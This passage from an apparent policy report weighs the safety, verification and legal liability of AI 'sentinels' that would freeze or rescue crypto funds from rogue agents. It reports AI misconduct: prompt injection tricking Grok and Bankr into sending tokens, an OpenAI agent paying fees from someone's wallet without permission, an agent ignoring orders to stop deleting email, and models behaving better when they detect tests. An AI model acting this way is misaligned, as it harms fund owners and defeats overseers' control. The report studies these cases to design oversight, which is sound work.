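In an arms race, when one side invests more, the other side's best response is to invest more too. The race settles if these responses are weak enough and escalates if they are strong.

Suppose a regulator and the people running rogue agents each spend $1 million in the first year. Every year after that, each side spends $1 million plus a fixed amount for every dollar the other spent the year before. The table gives each side's annual spending in millions of dollars.

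| Extra spending per dollar | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| $1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 | 20.78 |

Spending levels off at $2 million with the weaker response but keeps growing with the stronger one. If the two sides respond differently, spending settles when the product of their responses is below 1. For example, if the regulator added $1.50 for each dollar the other side spent, and the other side added only 50 cents for each dollar the regulator spent, the regulator would settle at $10 million and the other side at $6 million.

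Thieves might also spend less when the regulator spends more, in which case there would be no arms race. If a better sentinel cuts an attacker's chance of being first from a half to a quarter, the attacker's break-even sum in Gervais and Zhou's model rises from $6,000 to $12,000, and contracts worth less than that are no longer profitable to scan. But if $40 million is at stake, the attacker has a strong reason to spend more on being first. A sentinel could therefore deter small thefts while increasing competition over large ones.

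### Trading bots and the flash crash

Trading bots have already had something like an arms race on Ethereum. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2020) documented bidding wars over arbitrage trades. A rival would copy a bot's pending trade with a higher fee, the first bot would raise its own fee, and so on. Each bot's best reply was to outbid the other until the fee reached what the trade was worth. Much of the profit went to the miners who ordered the transactions.

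From 2021, a private auction run by the company Flashbots moved much of this bidding out of the public queue. The bots kept competing, but they could no longer see and respond to one another's bids as they had before.

A sentinel that tried to outbid a thief would enter the same kind of contest. A thief can offer 90% of the stolen money as a fee and still profit. To go first, the sentinel would have to offer more, from either public funds or the rescued money. The thief would get nothing, but validators might get most of what the sentinel saved.

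The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, is a different kind of precedent. A joint report that year by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described how a fund's program had begun selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

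An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The causes remain disputed, and US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. During the crash, the firms' programs were responding to one another under rules that people had already written, and sentinels would share that danger. This wasn't an arms race, because the firms weren't investing in better programs during those few minutes.

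### Four routes to escalation

Rogue agents could adapt to a sentinel without anyone planning it. Suppose 99% of agents use a method that the sentinel catches 90% of the time, and the other 1% use a method it catches half the time. If the survivors all copy themselves at the same rate, the ratio of the second group to the first grows fivefold each round. After three rounds, the harder-to-catch agents make up about 56% of the population. The Spore.fun agents passed randomly altered settings to their descendants, although that line died out.

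People can produce the same effect by copying whatever method worked last time. Individual agents might also learn to avoid the controls at exchanges, a possibility Marino and Juels raise in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. The regulator could retrain its sentinel on the agents it had missed, but it would first have to find out about them, and it might then have few examples to train on.

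Theft of the sentinel could also start an arms race. If it were as good at exploitation as the best rogue agents, its files would include a model skilled at attacking contracts and perhaps a list of unfixed flaws. Someone could copy those files without taking over the running system, and the regulator might not notice. To stay ahead of the stolen model, the regulator would have to build a better one. It could reduce this danger by using a model that anyone can rent, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but it would then give up much of its lead, and the list of flaws would still be worth stealing.

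Two sentinels could also mistake each other for rogue agents. Suppose one country's sentinel finds a flaw in a lending program and moves $40 million of deposits to a safe address. A second country's sentinel detects the deposits leaving in one transaction and asks the token's issuer to freeze that address. The first sentinel classifies the freeze as part of an attack and moves other vulnerable deposits before the second can reach them, which sets off more alarms. Each regulator might then give its sentinel more money and wider powers to prevent a repeat.

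Regulators could avoid much of this by having their sentinels sign rescue transactions with keys they had exchanged in advance. If two sentinels still clashed, a short automatic pause like the one that interrupted the flash crash would give officials time to call each other. But countries that distrust each other may be unwilling to exchange keys or let another country's sentinel act first.

In the last route, that distrust leads rival states to build their own sentinels. A system that can take endangered money out of a contract can take money out of a foreign contract too, and another government can't tell from the software how its owner will use it. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's protection looks to another like preparation for an attack. A thief has no reason to spend more than the theft is worth, but a government may spend far more than that to avoid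 depending on a rival. A sentinel that could only request freezes from issuers would seem less threatening than one that could break into contracts.

### Would attackers improve anyway?

Supporters of sentinels can reply that attackers will get better whether or not a regulator builds one. Exploitation scores rose quickly while no sentinel existed, and thieves can already profit from better tools. Xiao and colleagues justified publishing SCONE-bench the same way, saying that attackers have strong financial incentives to build such tools independently. This argument is convincing about AI's general skill at finding flaws, but it doesn't cover methods that agents would develop only to evade a sentinel.

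Defenders might also gain more than attackers from the same models. Developers can scan their code before launch, when nobody else has seen it and they can still change any of it. A scan with GPT-5 costs $1.22 on average, far less than many contracts hold. OpenAI has promised $10 million in free use of its models for defensive security work.

The tests don't yet show that advantage, since agents scored higher on exploitation than on repair in both EVMbench and CyberChainBench. The low repair scores matter less if an agent can find the flaw and leave a human developer to fix it. But the benefit would then go mainly to developers who check their code before launch, and they don't need a sentinel for that.

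Contracts already in use are harder to defend. Attackers' models will keep improving, while the code of many of these contracts can never change. If a sentinel finds a flaw in one, depositors could withdraw their money, but thieves could use a public warning to find the flaw.

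## How could anyone check that a sentinel is safe to switch on?

A regulator could produce good evidence that a sentinel runs the approved software and cannot exceed fixed limits. Evidence that the sentinel judges cases well, or that nobody can trick it, would be much weaker, because tests cover only the situations testers thought to include. The regulator would therefore have to switch the sentinel on with very little power and add more as the sentinel's record grew.

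"Safe" covers four separate claims:

- The approved software is running.
- The sentinel stays within fixed limits.
- Its judgements are good.
- Nobody can turn it against its operator or the public.

Evidence for one safety claim does little to support the others. A sentinel that runs approved software and obeys every limit could still freeze the wrong wallet, and one with excellent judgement could still act on evidence that a thief had planted.

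### Is the approved software running?

If the sentinel runs in a TEE, an outsider can check its software by remote attestation, a procedure that *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. The checker sends the machine a random number. The processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and settings that the TEE loaded at startup, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the approved version's hash. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old signed hash.

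Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried this on guardrails, programs that check an agent's inputs and replies. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. Running in the TEE made the system about 34% slower on average, which is probably acceptable for a sentinel. But one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and its attestation would still have been valid when it missed something. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

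A matching hash also means little to someone who doesn't know what the code does. The regulator could publish the code, but rogue agents would study it for weaknesses. Allen and colleagues describe a compromise in which an auditor inspects the code privately and links the audit to the code's hash. Outsiders can then confirm that the audited version is running, though they must trust the auditor.

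Anyone with physical access to the machine can also forge an attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and used it to extract signing keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status. With those keys they could sign false reports about software running outside any TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside what their products protect against.

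A guarded data centre would keep most attackers away from the sentinel's machine, but it would not reassure a citizen who distrusts the regulator, because the regulator controls who enters the building. The same essay suggests a partial remedy: several operators run the same program, so that one honest operator can notice a different result. But each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the sentinel's secrets, and ordinary language models can give different results on different hardware even without tampering.

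### Proving what the model computed

A cryptographic proof of inference does not rely on the processor. The regulator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The commitment works like a fingerprint, so the regulator can't swap the weights later without being detected. After each decision, a program produces a proof that those weights turned a particular input into a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge version also keeps the weights secret.

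These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds, on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Producing the proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

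At that speed, the proof arrives nearly eight Ethereum blocks after the decision. That is too late to authorise an emergency hold, but an official could use the proof when reviewing the hold within the hour. At 6.4 cents each, proving the decisions on all 5 million daily transactions in the earlier example would cost $320,000 a day. Proving only the 50 or so justified holds would cost about $3, but those proofs would not cover thefts that the sentinel failed to act on.

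Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Its designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol secure, but they tested the software that implements it without proving it correct.

The regulator would also have to run a slightly different model, because Sable can prove only exact whole-number arithmetic. In one test, the converted model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so test results for the original would not automatically apply to it. Even a perfect proof shows only that the model produced this answer from this input, not that the input is true or the answer sensible.

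### Can it exceed its limits?

The regulator can limit a sentinel's powers without understanding its model. Suppose a stablecoin issuer gives the power to freeze tokens to a smart contract and not to the sentinel itself. The sentinel can ask the contract for a hold, but the contract refuses if the total would pass a cap. If $a_i$ is the sum held in each active case and $L$ is the cap, the contract has to guarantee that

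$$\sum_i a_i \leq L.$$

Testing would involve trying many sequences of requests to find one that breaks the rule, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that no sequence can break it. The proof first shows that the rule is true when the contract starts, because the total is then zero. It then shows that no function in the contract can turn a state that obeys the rule into one that breaks it. The same method can prove that every hold expires after 300 blocks and that only an official can extend one.

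With a cap of $40 million, someone who stole the sentinel's key could freeze up to $40 million of innocent people's money for an hour. They could do the same in the next hour unless the contract also limited repeat holds on an address. The regulator can calculate this worst case before switching the sentinel on, but it cannot calculate in the same way how the model's judgement might fail. A lower cap reduces the possible harm, but a sentinel with a $1 million cap could save only a small part of the $40 million in the invented theft.

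The proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. It doesn't show that the cap is sensible, that the software translating the contract into machine code is free of errors, or that the sentinel has no other powers. For example, if the issuer also accepts the sentinel's requests by email, the sentinel can use them to get around the cap.

The contract's code also needs an off switch that works without the sentinel's cooperation. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, used her phone to order an agent to stop deleting her email. The agent ignored her orders, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. If a sentinel is sealed in a TEE and has sole control of its keys, the regulator could be unable to shut it down at all.

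*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a broader check for AI agents on supercomputers, which would attest both which code is running and whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. A sentinel's mandate is harder to turn into such constraints, because "hold only stolen money" requires a judgement about what is stolen that can't be reduced to a fixed rule.

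### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

Investigators would need a reliable record of what the sentinel did. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes and partly tests one way to keep it. Each agent has an identity certificate and signs records of its prompts, tool use and results. The regulator stores the records in its own database and groups them into batches of 128. Software hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until each batch has a single hash, called the Merkle root. The regulator puts that root on a permissioned blockchain, which only approved organisations can run.

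Changing a record afterwards would change the root. To show that a record belongs to a full batch of 128, the regulator supplies seven other hashes, since $2^7 = 128$. An outsider can then recompute the root from the record and those hashes. In tests, half of the full batches reached the blockchain within 174 milliseconds and 99% within 323.

Those times exclude the wait for a batch to fill. A sentinel that logged only 48 holds a day would need more than two and a half days to fill one. Until then, the regulator could change the batch's entries and nothing on the blockchain would reveal it. Closing each batch after a minute, full or not, would limit the wait to a minute. A regulator that ran all the blockchain's computers might also rewrite the roots, so outsiders should keep copies of them.

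Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature can't guarantee that a record is true. A Merkle root also can't reveal a record that nobody submitted. A sentinel's records would be easier to check than those of most software, because many of its interventions would appear on a public blockchain. An outsider could compare those interventions with the log and find any hold missing from it. But if the sentinel detected a theft and let it proceed, the blockchain would not show that it had detected the theft.

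The design leaves the sentinel's own software largely unchecked because it defers trusted execution environments (TEEs) and proofs of inference to future work. In the researchers' tests on a fixed collection of attacks, the sentinel's detector had an average score 15% and 17% higher than those of two existing detectors. These tests show little about how it would perform against attackers who know how it works.

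### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a sentinel goes through 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful intervention. Its true error rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of a perfect score is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 5\%,$$

so the test can't rule the rate out at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10 wrongful acts in 10,000. If each trial was one lawful transaction, the result would even be consistent with the 5,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example.

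As a rule of thumb, if a sentinel makes no errors in $n$ trials, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as $3/n$. Establishing a lower rate therefore takes proportionally more trials.

| Error rate to rule out | Perfect trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10.4 million | 31 million |

The last row is the error rate at which 99% of alarms would be correct in the earlier example. Past transactions are public, so a regulator could run 31 million trials without much difficulty. Making them independent is harder. If 3,000 trials consist of ten near-copies of each of 300 situations, they count as only about 300 independent trials, and the sentinel's true error rate could be 1%. Someone also has to decide which past transactions were lawful, because the ledger doesn't record that.

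### Opponents who look for mistakes

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the tests, but an opponent would look for cases that the tests missed. Suppose the sentinel makes a mistake in one situation in 10,000. An opponent who can try 10,000 random variations has a 63% chance of finding a mistake, and 30,000 tries raise that to 95%. The opponent can then keep repeating the variation that worked, so a sentinel that was almost perfect in testing could fail in every attack.

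People have already manipulated agents with wallets. Bankr, a trading service that carries out plain-language instructions, creates wallets for users of X, including one for the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In early May 2026, an attacker tricked Grok and Bankr into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr, about 80% of the money was returned.

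Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bankr halted all transactions and promised to cover the losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the security researcher Yu Xian suspected manipulation of the AI again, but one victim thought the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. The first theft is therefore much better evidence about manipulation than the second.

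A sentinel would have the same weakness if it read text that strangers could write. An attacker might trick it into classifying a theft as a rescue, or a competitor's funds as stolen. In the second case, the attacker wouldn't need to steal anything, because the sentinel itself would harm the competitor. The cap would limit that harm even if the deception worked.

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app in June. After failing to get free tokens for a test network, the model paid the fees from somebody's wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but a sentinel with its own wallet and a task to finish might similarly spend real money without permission.

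### Models that recognise tests

A sentinel might also behave better in a test than in use. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international group of experts, said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Training may have rewarded caution in situations that look like tests, so a model could behave differently in tests without having a hidden plan. Kurshan and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility of a model that conceals its true aims, which would undermine even advanced testing.

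If the sentinel recognised 90% of its 3,000 trials as tests and behaved more carefully in them, only the other 300 would show how it normally behaves, and the upper bound on its error rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognised all of them, a perfect score would show only that it can behave well.

Replays of famous thefts are probably easy to recognise as tests, because a model may have read about the thefts in training. Live transactions are harder to recognise as a test, and the regulator could feed them to the sentinel without telling it whether its decisions take effect. The sentinel might still work that out by checking the ledger for its own holds.

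### Who checks the checker?

An auditor can also make mistakes, take bribes or fall for the same tricks as the sentinel. Adding a second auditor to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second can fail in the same ways.

Spreading the work across several regulators and auditors, as Kurshan and colleagues propose, helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault one time in 1,000. If they all use the same model and share its blind spots, they may all miss it one time in ten. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, note that AI judges tend to favour output from their own family of models. They propose a panel of ordinary programs, AI models and human experts that vote with money at stake. They claim a mathematical guarantee that the results will be correct even if up to 30% of participants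 act maliciously. In their experiments the panel was 72.4% accurate, which was better than the alternatives they tried but far too low for it to approve a sentinel on its own.

Some checks don't need a trusted checker. Anyone can recompute a Merkle root, verify a proof of inference or run a published proof about the capping contract through their own software, so those parts of the system don't need further layers of checkers. Whether a particular freeze was justified is a matter of judgement, and officials, and eventually courts, would have to examine individual cases, however good the auditors were.

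### A trial in stages

No test can show in advance that a sentinel is safe, so a regulator could grant it powers only as it meets set thresholds. The thresholds below are illustrative, and nobody has tried them.

| Stage | What the sentinel may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Record what it would have done | Over six months, reviewers judge 90% of its proposed holds justified, and it would have acted in time in half of confirmed thefts |
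| Advice | Recommend holds to an official, who decides | Reviewers judge 99% of its recommendations justified, and officials reject 95% of the wrong ones that testers plant |
| Short holds | Hold a capped sum for an hour without prior review | It makes no wrongful hold in 3,000, officials review every hold before it expires, and hired attackers fail to provoke a wrongful one |
| Wider powers | Hold larger sums or act on more networks, still under a cap | None; a serious wrongful hold or a failed off switch sends it back a stage |

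The requirement to catch thefts stops a sentinel from passing by doing nothing. The planted recommendations test whether officials approve everything, which would add delay without protection. Staff should also use the off switch in unannounced drills at every stage.

The condition for wider powers would be very hard to meet. TRM Labs counted nearly 150 hacks in 2025, so a sentinel that made one hold per hack would take about 20 years to reach 3,000 holds. A regulator could settle for 300 holds without an error, which would take about two years, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The smaller and more frequent thefts in the invented network would provide 3,000 holds in about two months, but a good record on those might not predict how well the sentinel would handle a $40 million theft by a capable agent.

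Every new model would have to start again, because one model's record is poor evidence about another. Observation alone would take six months, so a replacement would be at least six months old when it began to act, while rogue agents could adopt new models at once. The regulator could keep the old sentinel working while the new one observed, and let the new one advise as soon as it met the first condition. But the regulator would still have to choose between a sentinel with a long record and one that could keep up with rogue agents.

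## Who would answer for a sentinel's mistakes?

The authority that switched a sentinel on should answer for its mistakes. That authority would be easy to identify but much harder to make pay, because state immunity and the limits on claims against governments could leave a foreign company without any court that would award it damages.

### A wrongful freeze

Suppose a lawful remittance company keeps $6 million in a dollar stablecoin to pay out its customers' transfers. It has also borrowed against $5 million of ether. One night the price of ether drops, and the company's AI agent tops up the collateral with forty small transfers through several exchanges. A sentinel run by a financial authority in another country classifies the transfers as laundering. At the sentinel's request, the stablecoin's issuer freezes the company's address, and the validators of a smaller network, where the company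 keeps some spare cash, start refusing its transactions.

The lending program sells the ether that night at a 10% penalty, which costs the company $500,000. Within the hour, an official with a long queue extends the hold for 30 days. The company can't pay its customers and closes in the third week. On day 25 the authority admits the error and the issuer lifts the freeze.

The company's liquidator gets the $6 million back. Interest at 5% for 25 days would add about $20,500. If the business was worth $8 million before the freeze, the total loss is about $8.5 million. A rule that only returned the money with interest would cover about 0.24% of that loss.

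Answering for a sentinel's mistake can mean explaining it, taking the blame, paying for the damage or putting it right. No single party involved is well placed to do all four.

| Party | Explain | Take the blame | Pay | Put it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, from its rules and logs | For the error rate and staffing it accepted | It should, but immunity may protect it | Can withdraw the request |
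| Official on duty | Why they extended the hold | Most exposed | Rarely in person | Can end the hold |
| Model's developer | How the model works in general | If it hid a known flaw | Perhaps the authority, under contract | Can fix only later versions |
| Server operator | What ran, and when | If it ran the wrong version | Perhaps the authority, under contract | Can stop the sentinel, but not lift the freeze |
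| Token issuer | Only who asked for the freeze | If it ignored its own procedures | Possibly | Can unfreeze in the next block |
| Validators | Very little | Spread over many | Untested | Can accept the transactions again |

### Could nobody be to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People normally blame a manufacturer or operator who could have predicted and controlled the machine. If the machine changes its own behaviour in use, neither could have done so, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon chose to commit a war crime, neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the weapon itself could fairly bear responsibility. He thought that using such weapons would be wrong because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

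Hu and Rong cite Peter Königs (2022), who replies that anyone claiming such a gap must specify when and why it arises. That is hard to do for a public sentinel. The authority knew that some freezes would be wrong, even if nobody foresaw this particular one. It read the test results, set the threshold and decided how many officials would review the holds. If it accepted one wrongful hold in 100 and the sentinel makes 500 holds a year, it planned for about five wrongful holds a year.

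A defender of Matthias could answer that responsibility for a policy is different from blame for a particular act. If the authority tested carefully, hired enough reviewers and still froze the company's money, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the company could still receive compensation. Governments routinely pay people whose land they take for a road, although nobody has done anything wrong.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. If a sentinel freezes something by mistake and nobody was at fault, this leaves at most a gap in culpability, because the head of the authority can still explain the freeze to a parliament and staff still have a duty to prevent another. The gap could be wider if the authority could no longer shut the sentinel down.

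Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The official who extended the hold is in that position. If thirty holds arrive in an hour, the official has two minutes for each, but an inquiry would find the official's signature on the extension long before it examined the staffing budget.

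Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable also objects to the word "rogue". In TechRadar's *'Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame'* (2026), he holds the developer responsible for a model's basic safety and the organisation that deploys it for the permissions it receives. By this division, the authority would answer for giving a sentinel the power to freeze money, and the developer for a model that performed worse than promised.

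### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under the human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor such a system, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A sentinel that froze money first and let officials reverse the freeze could therefore arguably comply.

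No court has tested that reading, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. An authority that put a sentinel into service before then would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly redesigned the sentinel.

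Even then, the duties might not cover this sentinel. Most of the law-enforcement entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* concern natural persons (people, not companies). Examples from the European Commission suggest that tools that detect suspicious transaction patterns are not high-risk unless they also assess personal characteristics. This creates an incentive to build cruder sentinels. A sentinel that looked up who was behind an address before freezing it would probably make fewer mistakes, but the lookup could make it high-risk, whereas one that examined only the transfers might escape the rules.

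The company's right to an explanation depends on the same classification. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* lets an affected person ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. It is unclear whether a company counts as an affected person.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, deals more directly with decisions that no person has reviewed. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception allows such decisions when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score could itself count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relied on it heavily. By the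 same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to an authority that leaves the final step to the token issuer.

When an authority acts to prevent or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A parliament that wanted a sentinel would therefore probably have to pass a law authorising it, and an individual whose wallet the sentinel froze could demand that an official review the case. The remittance company would not have this right, because the GDPR and the directive protect only natural persons.

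### Freezing first and hearing later

Courts have long let governments seize movable property without warning. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht before any hearing, partly because someone could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court ordinarily required a hearing before the government seized a house, which the owner couldn't move. Stablecoins are more like the yacht because their holder can transfer them before a hearing.

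The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Kadi* (2008). It accepted that an asset freeze may depend on surprise, but it annulled the freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets because the authorities had never given him their reasons or a proper chance to answer them. A sentinel could fit this pattern if the authority explained each freeze soon afterwards.

In the yacht ruling, though, the Supreme Court relied partly on the fact that government officials, not self-interested private parties, had decided on the seizure. If a sentinel decides instead, a court would have to determine whether it is enough that officials wrote its rules in advance. The remittance company might never get to raise that question, because US courts generally extend constitutional due process to foreigners abroad only if they have substantial connections with the country.

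### Acting and suing across a border

Under the rule in the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without permission. An order to a domestic issuer appears to respect this rule, but it also freezes money that a foreign company depends on, and computers in many countries keep the ledger that records that money. Whether this counts as enforcement abroad is untested. If the issuer is in a third country, the authority usually has to ask that country's government for help or ask the issuer to cooperate voluntarily.

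Taking money is legally riskier than having an issuer freeze it. The issuer uses a function of its own contract, so it isn't breaking into anything. Using a sentinel to exploit a flaw in a foreign contract, even to rescue deposits, might count as unauthorised access under that country's law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but not by foreign ones, and the exemption is no defence in a foreign court.

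If the remittance company sued in its own country, the authority would probably claim state immunity, which generally protects foreign governments from lawsuits over official acts but not commercial ones. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), the US Supreme Court treated the use of police powers as an official act, and a freeze looks much like a use of those powers.

The company could sue in the authority's country instead. If that is the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by an "employee of the Government". A sentinel is not an employee, so the company would have to find a negligent person behind it. The Act also excludes claims based on policy choices, which might include the choice of an acceptable error rate, and claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the foreign-country exclusion to any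 injury suffered abroad, even if officials caused it from inside the United States. The company could argue that it lost the use of its tokens where the issuer is based, but its business failed in its home country.

Companies have somewhat more scope to recover losses under European law. A company can claim damages from an EU member state if the state's sufficiently serious breach of EU law directly caused its loss. The authority would no doubt argue that the company failed because the price of ether fell.

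### Claims against everyone else

Because the authority is so hard to sue, the company would probably turn to the issuer. DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police* describes a dispute much like the invented case. Tether froze $44.7 million in April 2025, and Riverstone Consultancy, a company in Texas, sued to get it back. According to *How To Freeze Stablecoin?*, Riverstone claims that the police request was informal and that Tether told it to contact the Bulgarian authorities, who didn't respond.

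Riverstone accuses Tether of breach of fiduciary duty and conversion (wrongly controlling someone else's property). It also claims unjust enrichment, because Tether still earns interest on the assets behind the frozen tokens. These are only allegations. Gilbert, who reported the story, also quotes a claim that Riverstone is a shell company that moves money back and forth between blockchains.

In another suit, two Thai businessmen are trying to recover about $42.4 million from Tether. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* reports that Tether froze all ten addresses within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025. The warrant cited in the complaint is dated 19 February 2026, 112 days later. If the courts find for Tether in cases like these, a company whose funds a sentinel wrongly froze could lose the best defendant it has left to sue.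 If they find against Tether, issuers may refuse a sentinel's requests until they see a court order, which would make the sentinel much slower.

Getting off a blacklist seems to be rare. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by EMM Legal, which sells help with appeals, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in twelve months and that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. This could mean that Tether is right nearly every time or that appeals seldom work.

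The developer and the server operator have contracts with the authority, which could recover money from them if they breached those contracts. The remittance company has no contract with either. The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate only individuals, not companies.

It is unclear what duties validators would owe. In *Tulip Trading* (2023), England's Court of Appeal allowed a case to proceed on the claim that Bitcoin's developers owed duties to coin holders, but it ended without a trial on the point. The case also concerned developers, not validators, who are more numerous and often anonymous.

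### Two systems that accused the wrong people

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and in some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. If the figures disagreed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed sum. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

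The state later reviewed these decisions. About 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but still left it very high, which suggests that requiring an official's approval would not be enough to make a sentinel reliable.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state settled that year for $20 million.

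Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It began in 2015 and used automated data matching to recover welfare payments, according to Xinhua's *Aussie govt reaches record settlement with victims of illegal debt collection scheme* (2025). The scheme averaged a person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and claimed benefits from January would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen on benefits. The government then expected the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips.

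The government had no legal power to raise debts from averages alone, even against people who did owe something, so an error rate would miss part of the problem. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025), and found that it had caused multiple suicides, according to The Sun Malaysia.

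Taxpayers covered the cost. According to RNZ (2025), the 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Officials have faced some personal consequences. In 2024 the public-service commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times.

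Neither case involved a responsibility gap, since everyone knew which government to sue. The victims still waited years, even though they lived and could vote in the country concerned and could join a class action. The foreign remittance company would have none of those advantages.

### A company for the sentinel?

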